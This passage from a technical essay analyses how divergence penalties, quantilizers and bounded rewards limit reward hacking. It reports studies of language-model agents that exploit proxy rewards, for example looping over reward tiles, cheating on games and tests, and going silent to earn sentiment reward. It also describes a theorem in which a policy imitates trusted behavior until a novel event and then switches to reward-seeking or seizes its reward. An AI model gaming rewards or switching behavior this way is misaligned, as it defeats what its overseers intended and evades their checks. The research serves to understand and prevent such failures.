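The only RLHF comparison is between KL and chi-squared divergence. The average rewards were close, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent. When another language model judged the outputs against the reference model's, all five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 percent of the time, but one KL run won only 12 percent.

### From single replies to agents

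The RLHF row has no separate state-action results because, for single replies, the two kinds of penalty are the same. A developer draws a prompt from a fixed set, and the model replies once. The reply doesn't affect which prompts come next, so the trained and reference policies face the same situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this equivalence also holds for KL divergence when each token counts as a separate action and the penalty is summed over the tokens. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text. An unusual text therefore contains unusual token choices, which the penalty already includes. In a plant, however, many different sequences of ordinary valve moves can produce the same high tank level.

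An agent that uses tools is more like a plant, because each action changes the situation for the next. In *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution*, a 2025 paper on training such agents, the model bases each action on a history that includes the output of earlier tool calls. Developers may still use the familiar KL penalty toward a reference policy, as with the research agent described in *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025). Laidlaw and colleagues expected action-level and occupancy-level penalties to have different effects as developers began to train agents over many turns.

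How much the states can differ when the actions are similar depends on what counts as the state. *DRIFT* (2026) treats the whole history of an interaction as the state and penalizes the KL divergence between whole histories. Given the same history, the environment responds the same way to the learned policy and the reference policy, so its probabilities cancel, leaving only the sum of the penalties on the model's own outputs. But users also care about the condition in which an agent leaves files, accounts and servers, and many different histories can lead to the same condition.

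Suppose a reference agent leaves a temporary access permission open after 1 task in 100, and the trained agent does so after 2 in 100. The divergence is about 0.004 nats per task. The number of open permissions is a slow variable, like the tank level. If nobody closes the permissions, about 20 will be open after 1,000 tasks instead of 10.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far several models diverged from GPT-4.1 on each turn of a conversation with increasingly conflicting instructions. Each model's divergence settled around a steady level, which is mildly reassuring about those conversations. But the drifting tank also has a constant divergence per minute, so a steady divergence per turn can't rule out a buildup elsewhere.

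An agent's memory can also act as a slow variable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on games with opportunities to cheat. When memory carried over between games, models that cheated tended to cheat again. An action-level penalty might miss this because it compares the agent with a reference model that has the same memory, which might also cheat.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games. In a boat race, the agent was supposed to complete laps but earned points for crossing arrow tiles. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow, producing a strange pattern of visits from ordinary moves. At the two largest sizes, their visible reward rose to about 22, while a hidden score for real progress ended near zero. Completing laps would have given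 a hidden score of about 50. A small bonus for randomness did not stop the looping, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

An occupancy penalty would detect such a loop as an unusual concentration of visits, but it might not lead to a better policy, because the original models were also poor at the game. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a state-level term to agent training for a different purpose, to encourage agents to visit more states within an episode. The term reduced repeated and invalid actions in simulated household and shopping tasks. None of these studies compares action-level and state-level penalties toward a reference policy on the same language-model agent, so the case for using state-level penalties on such agents rests mainly on the theory and the control simulations.

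### The costs of penalizing states

Developers can penalize unfamiliar states directly. In plant control, HOFLON's autoencoder and DeepThermal's density filter do something similar by penalizing rare combinations of state and action. But a state penalty is harder to compute than an action penalty, because developers can usually calculate a controller's action probabilities but have to estimate how often it visits each state.

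Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator had been trained too little in each cycle. As a result, some policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, which in theory should have incurred an unlimited penalty. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced these visits significantly. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

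Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. The method also needs fresh runs of the reference policy in every cycle, which are easy to get in a simulator but usually impractical in a plant.

The penalty can also become numerically unstable, because it grows exponentially with the discriminator's output. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap it because training failed otherwise. The cap limits the penalty on the most unfamiliar states, where in theory it should be largest. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed their results only slightly.

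Even a perfect estimate cannot always separate improvement from reward hacking. Suppose a reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a genuinely better policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and a hacking policy earns 30 at a divergence of 4. The better policy scores above the reference only if the penalty weight is below 2, and above the hacking policy only if the weight is above 8, so no weight ranks the better policy first.

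Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for suitable penalty weights in four grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward. They tested two divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies, with ten runs of each combination in each grid world. Some weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward first in only 42 of the 160 cases, and no weight did so in any run of one grid world.

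Opryshko and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they ranked three fixed policies without training a new one under the penalty. A policy between the three might have scored higher and still been safe. Their result seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in the tomato world, but the two groups used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made 10 percent of its actions random, so a much better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of each world without the exploit, and its behavior carried over imperfectly to the full version.

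A plant must sometimes enter unfamiliar states. Suppose operators used a reactor's emergency cooling for one hour last year, and a controller now needs it for one hour of an eight-hour shift. Over that shift, the controller uses emergency cooling about 1,100 times as often as the operators did, a log-ratio of 7 nats. An action-level penalty would be zero if the controller did exactly what operators do in such an emergency. A state-level penalty would discourage it from using the cooling at all, unless the engineers exempted emergencies or the safety system could override the controller.

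Start-ups, product changes and a summer hotter than any in the records raise the same problem in a milder form. In a heat wave, the penalty partly reflects conditions that the controller did not cause and can't avoid. Engineers could limit the comparison to records from similar conditions, but that leaves fewer records for each estimate.

When engineers know which slow variable matters, they can put a limit or an alarm on it directly, as they would for a tank level. An occupancy penalty is more useful for variables that nobody thought to limit, as long as the plant measures them. A discriminator can't detect deposits building up in a pipe if nothing in its data reflects them.

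## How much harm a divergence budget permits

A cap on total divergence over a whole response or shift limits how far a policy can drift, but engineers also need to know how much more likely a rare disaster can become within that cap. With KL divergence, a budget of even a few nats permits a far larger increase than they might expect.

### Rare events under a KL limit

Let p be the probability of some event under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, cannot increase the KL divergence. A policy within d nats of the reference must therefore satisfy

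q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ d

The terms q · ln q and (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) add up to at least −ln 2, and (1 − q) · ln(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. That leaves q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ d, or

q ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Solving the first inequality exactly gives somewhat lower figures. A policy can reach them by raising the event's probability and scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes by the same factor.

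| Divergence budget (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | Highest probability of a one-in-a-trillion event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 76% | 39% |

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats per continuation. That is enough for something the original model would write once in a million times to become the tuned model's usual response. At 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), a one-in-a-million event could happen every time. The drifting tank used 15 nats in one shift.

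An event's rarity under the reference policy gives little protection, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the event's probability under that policy. With a divergence budget of 1 or 10 nats, making the event a million times rarer only cuts its highest possible probability roughly in half.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely under the reference policy. This is true of outcomes that were impossible under the reference policy, but for rare outcomes it is true only if the limit is tiny. For example, keeping a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand requires a limit of about 0.006 nats.

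These figures are upper bounds. A policy reaches them only if it uses its whole divergence budget to make one event more likely, and optimization won't push it to do that unless the event scores well on the proxy reward. But designers rarely know in advance which rare events their proxy scores too highly.

### Quantilizers

A designer can limit the probability ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction of what the reference policy would do (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

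An engineer could quantilize a plant's next shift at the top tenth by drawing many plans from a model of the operators, discarding the worst-scoring nine tenths, and choosing one of the rest at random. Each surviving plan becomes 10 times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. The KL divergence from the operator model is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 1 in 100,000. A policy constrained only to the same KL divergence can raise that probability to about 20 percent.

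The same ratio limits every hidden cost. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it. No plan is more than 10 times as likely as under the reference policy ρ, so

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ Σ 10 · ρ(a) · c(a) = 10 · average cost under the reference

Suppose operators have a one-in-a-million chance per shift of an accident that costs $50 million, so accidents cost an average of $50 a shift. The average is at most $500 a shift with the quantilizer, but it could be about $10 million with an arbitrary policy that has a divergence of 2.3 nats.

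The bound on harm does not depend on how well the optimizer ranks the plans, so a stronger optimizer does not weaken it. But the bound loosens as the designer demands better plans. A quantilizer that draws from the top hundredth can cause up to 100 times as much expected harm as the reference policy.

MIRI notes that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. If a policy made one plan more than 10 times as likely as the reference does, a cost that fell only on that plan would break the bound. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost therefore can't make any plan more than 10 times as likely. Within that limit, it earns the most reward by making the best plans 10 times as likely and never choosing the rest.

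This protection sacrifices relatively little performance. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.15 for the best policy at the same KL divergence. To match the quantilizer's protection against a one-in-a-million event with a KL limit alone, a designer would have to cut the budget to about 0.000014 nats, which allows a gain of only about 0.005 standard deviations.

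Two systems with equal KL divergence from a reference model can carry very different risks. Language-model developers already use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that scores highest. No response becomes more than n times as likely as before, because the chosen response must be one of the n draws. With the best of 1,000, a one-in-a-million response appears at most about once in 1,000 times. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same divergence, 5.9 nats, could produce that response 48 percent of the time.

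### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions. If a controller quantilizes at the top tenth every minute, each action can be ten times as likely as it was under the operators. These ratios multiply, so after six minutes a particular sequence of actions can be a million times as likely. Quantilizing whole shifts avoids this, but the engineer has to generate and score whole-shift plans, and the controller has less freedom to respond as conditions change.

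The cost bound also treats everything the proxy leaves out as harmful. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows what happens when operators' actions also have hidden benefits. Suppose nine tenths of their actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other tenth a hidden harm of 9. These average to zero, so the operators' record looks fine. If the proxy ranks the harmful tenth highest, a top-tenth quantilizer chooses only from that tenth, and its hidden reward averages −9.

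Operators could easily have such habits. For example, they might run a pump below its rated speed because it vibrates, even though the proxy has no term that rewards this. Carey proves that if hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

Another of Carey's results applies to plant controllers that always choose the setting with the best penalized score. When settings are continuous, the reference policy gives any exact setting a probability of zero, so the ratio of the controller's probability to the reference's is unlimited, and the hidden harm from that setting could be arbitrarily large. This is a worst case, because real damage seldom depends on whether a valve is open 40.01 or 40.02 percent. Assuming that harm changes smoothly with the setting would restore some protection.

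Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three tasks, a mix of simple control problems and video games, with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In the hopping task, the proxy rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. They achieved a higher true reward than the optimizer on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on hopping, and only when they copied the top hundredth of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Because each setting had only five training runs and the quantilizers copied the demonstrations imperfectly, the results are better evidence about how hard it is to build a quantilizer than about the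 theorem.

### One policy measured four ways

Chi-squared divergence falls between a KL limit and a cap on ratios. For an event with probabilities p and q, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² must satisfy

(q − p)² / ( p · (1 − p) ) ≤ χ²

so q can be at most about p + √(χ² · p). A chi-squared divergence of 1 lets a one-in-a-million event reach about 0.1 percent.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows any event's probability to rise by up to 0.1, so an event that was impossible under the reference policy could happen up to 10 percent of the time.

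The table takes four limits that a top-tenth quantilizer only just meets and shows what other policies could do within each of them.

| Limit | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-trillion event |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome more than 10 times as likely | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 0.3% | 3 in a million |
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 20% | 9.5% |
| Total variation distance of 0.9 | 90% | 90% |

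Cohen and colleagues prove a further weakness of total variation. If a policy maximizes the proxy reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal under the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. The optimizer moves probability from wherever it adds least to the proxy reward to the highest-scoring behavior, however strange, because total variation measures only how much probability moves, regardless of which behavior receives it.

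The first three limits are all Rényi divergences, a family that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Each divergence in the family has an order, α. The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. For a given policy, the divergence never decreases as α increases. A top-tenth quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10 at every order, because all the outcomes it keeps have the same probability ratio.

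The order also determines how strongly the best policy responds to an extreme score. Under a KL penalty, a response's weight (the factor by which the policy multiplies its reference probability) grows exponentially with its reward. Zhang and colleagues show that under a chi-squared limit, the weight is proportional to how far the reward exceeds some threshold, and is zero below it. At higher orders the weight grows more slowly above the threshold, and as the order approaches infinity it becomes flat, as in a quantilizer. If an exploit scores 100 points above the threshold and a good response scores 10 points above it, the chi-squared policy gives the exploit 10 times the good response's weight. A KL-penalized policy with a penalty coefficient of 1 gives it e⁹⁰ times the weight.

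This helps explain why researchers keep returning to chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the correlated-proxy theorem. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that chi-squared divergence measures uncertainty better than KL divergence, and presents a training method based on it that provably reduces over-optimization.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

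The rare-event bound limits how often an event happens, not how large its reward is. A very rare event can therefore still dominate the average if its reward is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and considers how each is distributed under the reference policy. It proves that if the proxy reward has a finite average and a heavy tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

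The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and scale up the responses that score above t until their total probability is c/t, for some constant c. Scale the rest down to make room. Since the added probability sits on scores above t, the average rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / (reference probability of exceeding t) )

Suppose the reference probability of exceeding t is 1/t² for every t above 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, a one-in-a-million class of responses rises to 1 in 100. The divergence is

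0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The guaranteed increase in the average is about 10. The actual increase is about 20, because scores above t average 2t when the tail has this shape.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, reference | Probability of exceeding t, new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
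| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.00024 |

The logarithm in the formula grows much more slowly than t, so dividing it by t makes the divergence approach zero as t increases. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and the same construction with c = 10 would have a divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold.

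The proxy reward can improve hugely without any rise in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, any change in its average must approach zero as the divergence does. For a normally distributed true reward, a policy with a divergence of 0.00015 nats can gain at most 0.017 standard deviations, so the model is almost exactly as useful as before.

Such a policy would be hard to catch by sampling. In the second row of the table, it scores above the threshold once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the reference. A reviewer who read 1,000 responses would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one above the threshold.

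"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. Real catastrophe is possible if the losses themselves are heavy-tailed, because the same construction can then add 20 to the average loss at a divergence of 0.00015 nats. This seems the more serious possibility for a plant, where most faults do little damage but a very few could destroy the site. Whether a policy increases those losses depends on whether the proxy rewards behavior that leads to them.

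The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, because the normalizing total Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence will both keep growing during training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

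They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. The optimizer can then raise the average proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the extra divergence by making exploits rarer or ordinary responses worse. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, the optimizer loses less by giving up quality than by giving up exploits. Their argument relies on a toy model and is not a theorem.

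### What light tails restore

If the error is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the proxy. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the true reward without limit. Some of the optimization then goes into increasing the error, but the rest still improves the responses.

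Independence is a strict condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and in between it has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses in the middle range with large positive errors. They state that the average true reward among responses above a proxy threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation shows that it goes to 1, because a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, but the average still stops rising.

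This kind of dependence could reconcile the theorem with Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that policies optimized for high error may produce features that reduce the true reward. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments might instead have had heavy-tailed error.

To see which kind of tail real reward models have, they examined two open ones, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to also score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores of random tokens. The larger reward model's scores of random tokens were ambiguous.

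Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence they found scored only a few points above ordinary text, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

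These results are reassuring about those two models under that search. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the researchers say a stronger search might find heavier tails. Light-tailed scores are also only indirect evidence that the error is light-tailed, since nobody observed the error.

Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavy-tailed rewards, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores raised to a high power. Raising scores to the eighth power preserves the ranking of responses and leaves a score of 1 unchanged, but turns a score of 3 into 6,561. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and leveled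 off.

In a second experiment, heavy tails arose without any rescaling. The researchers trained a policy to search for meaningless token patterns that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's score eventually fell as the targeted score rose. Penalties of order 2 and 4 reduced both effects. An optimizer can apparently create heavy tails by finding flaws in the reward model that ordinary text does not expose, so the tail measured before training may differ from the one that develops during training.

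The comparison probably makes the Rényi penalties look somewhat better than they are. All of them used a penalty weight of 1, and because Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, the same weight restrains a policy at least as strongly at a higher order. The accompanying proof covers tails such as e^(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t². For a tail of 1/t², each policy in the table's first two rows has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence the exploit requires. For a heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, raising the threshold still reduces it. A cap on probability ratios also covers these power laws, because a top-tenth quantilizer's average reward is finite whenever the reference's is. In the 1/t² example, the quantilizer's average is about 6.3, compared with 2 for the reference.

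### What bounding a reward does and does not fix

A reward with an upper and a lower limit cannot be heavy-tailed, so bounding the reward removes this failure. Many plant rewards have natural bounds. A cooling plant cannot use less than zero energy, and a temperature sensor has a finite range. But a controller often maximizes a learned value estimate, which can be wrong by far more than any real reward. Engineers can clip the estimate to the largest possible discounted total, which is 100 times the largest reward per step at a discount factor of 0.99. Trading profit, when used as a controller's reward, has no comparable bound, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

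For language models, rewards are bounded when they come from a pass/fail test of a program or a judge who scores answers from 1 to 10. Learned reward models usually produce a raw score with no set limit. A language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so the scores always have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it may be too high to be a useful bound.

With a bounded reward, the KL penalty caps probability ratios after all. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, notes that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, their probabilities under the best penalized policy differ by a factor of exp(reward gap/β). If R is the full range of the reward, that policy therefore makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does.

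| Penalty weight β as a share of the reward range | Largest possible ratio | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 99.8% |

The cap is strict when the penalty weight is high, but it rules out almost nothing when the weight is low. For a plant, the relevant range is the range of total reward over the whole period, so a bound that is tight for one minute can be loose for a shift.

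Even rare proxy errors of modest size can lead to a policy that gives mostly bad outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that usually gives good outputs, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally gives bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the good outputs correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is 1 and the original model gives a bad output 1 time in 1,000, the proxy's mean squared error on that model's outputs is only 0.004. Yet at a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward gives a bad output 96 percent of the time.

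Cohen and colleagues likewise found that agents limited to 10 or 20 nats of divergence per episode still learned to exploit a reward bounded between 0 and 1. The programming rewards in UK AISI's experiments were also bounded, and the models learned to cheat on the tests.

Bounding a reward can also remove extreme values that were correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If designers clip its profits and losses, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A plant controller would have the same fault if its penalty for an accident were capped at the penalty for a minor leak. However, researchers who train programs to play Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1, apparently without much harm.

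The problem gets worse if the designer applies a bounded function only to the average score and leaves each response's score heavy-tailed. A policy can then earn nearly all the available reward from very rare extreme responses, and any further gain comes from moving closer to the reference. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies in this setup are about as useful as the original model.

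A divergence bound does not correct the proxy's ranking of outputs, so designers may need to find the overrated outputs and relabel them. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that labeling the original model's outputs is a poor way to find them. Suppose the bad outputs in their example come in 100 equally likely kinds, and an expert label corrects only the kind it is attached to. Even with 71,000 labels on the original model's outputs, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the retrained policy still gives bad outputs more than 70 percent of the time. Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws the outputs to label from a distribution designed to cover the policies that training might produce. With this method, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every kind with 95 percent probability, provided the proxy's errors stay within assumed limits that designers typically cannot verify. In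 experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while labels on the original model's outputs did not.

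## When the reference is only a model of the trusted behavior

People trust the behavior that a reference policy models, such as the summaries that Reddit users wrote or the moves that operators made. Nobody can compute the probability that those people would have taken a given action, so developers and engineers fit a model to records of their behavior and penalize distance from the model. A policy can stay close to that model and still do things the people would never do. Cohen and colleagues examine this problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

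### Two short distances and a long one

KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, does not obey the triangle inequality. If a town and a village are each 5 kilometers from a bridge, they are at most 10 kilometers apart. Cohen and colleagues use a coin that never lands heads to show that this reasoning fails for KL divergence.

To put numbers on their example, suppose a modeler has seen 998 tosses of the trusted coin, all tails. Heads might still be possible, so the modeler uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary toss of each kind and gives heads a 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that a policy copies the model exactly. The trusted coin's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats, and the policy's is 0. But the policy's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces heads and the coin never does.

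The gap can matter even when it is finite. Suppose the trusted coin lands heads once in a billion tosses, the model still puts the probability of heads at one in 1,000, and the policy lands heads once in ten. The policy is 0.37 nats from the model and 1.75 nats from the coin, so an engineer watching the penalty would see about a fifth of the real divergence.

The problem arises because the two divergences run in opposite directions. Training a model on records minimizes KL(people ‖ model), the same reversed divergence as in the driving studies, which hardly penalizes the model for giving a little probability to things people never do. The penalty on the policy, KL(policy ‖ model), averages over what the policy does, so an optimizer can steer the policy toward exactly those things.

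In the coin example, more data narrow the gap slowly. The penalty for landing heads every time is 6.9 nats per toss after 998 tails and 9.2 after ten times as many.

### Switching when something new happens

According to the paper's main theorem, more data hardly help in an unprecedented situation. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the recorded behavior. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler programs count for more, and programs that predict the records badly lose weight. The imitator's probability for an action is the weighted average over all the programs. Computer scientists call this Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

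Adding a few lines of code to any program that imitates the operators well can produce a program that imitates them until some event E happens, then does whatever earns a high proxy reward. If the addition is Δ bits long, the altered program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio between their weights.

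Every program in the mixture has an altered twin of this kind. When E happens for the first time, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking behavior. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a pure reward seeker would give it. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

KL(reward seeker ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2

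for the whole of the system's remaining life. If Δ is 20 bits, the limit is 13.9 nats. The optimizer can imitate its reference at no cost until E happens and save its budget for the switch.

The policy incurs the penalty only once because the imitator predicts from the history so far, including the policy's own actions, as if the trusted person had produced it. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that a speaker never says anything, and its other hypotheses put the chance of silence at 1 percent each time. A policy that stays silent then incurs the following penalties.

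| Silence | Imitator's probability | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| Second | 10% | 2.3 |
| Third | 91% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The total never exceeds ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, however long the silence lasts. Without the silent hypothesis, each silence would add 4.6 nats to the total, so twenty would add 92.

The length Δ covers a description of the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. More training data affect only the description of the event, because events that have already happened no longer count as unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses points in time, such as "step one billion", which takes only a few symbols to write and has never happened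 before it arrives. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Whether the divergence from the switch counts as small depends on the budget. The fixed part of Δ, which Cohen and colleagues call small, has to include a search procedure and Bayes's rule. If Δ came to 300 bits, the switch could produce as much as 208 nats of divergence, far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in a single continuation. But the theorem counts divergence over a lifetime, and 208 nats is small compared with the roughly 16,000 nats a year that the drifting tank would use at 15 nats a shift and three shifts a day.

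The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the limit, and it also implies that an optimizer may find one. An optimizer that finds the highest proxy reward under the limit must get at least as much proxy reward as the switching policy. If every policy with a nearly maximal proxy reward is dangerous, the one it finds is dangerous too. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for an agent clever enough to take control of its own reward.

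No current system is that clever, and no real imitator performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so they expect the problem to matter more as imitators improve.

### A teacher who stops talking

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

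The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a set divergence budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

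The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. They used much of their budget on the first few silences and very little on the rest. A 10-nat budget was too small to guarantee silence, but the agents with that budget used almost all of it moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

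When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same and trained the agents further, empty replies remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. This happened even though the average divergence per token had halved, which might have been expected to make the agents look more normal.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts.

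| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 20-nat agents | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| Reference against 10-nat agents | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A policy can become easier to predict as it moves away from familiar behavior. For example, a teacher who never speaks is easy to predict, but few human teachers behave that way.

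These agents may have been further from human teachers than from Mixtral. Their divergence from Mixtral was at most 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly answering a student with nothing. If they are right, the agents' divergence from real teachers was more than 10 nats. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

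The theory depends on four claims: an imitator leaves some probability on behavior that people would never show, an optimizer exploits that probability, the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, and the policies that earn nearly the highest reward are simple. Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports all but the last. Silence was probably close to the best strategy available, but that is not why it was simple.

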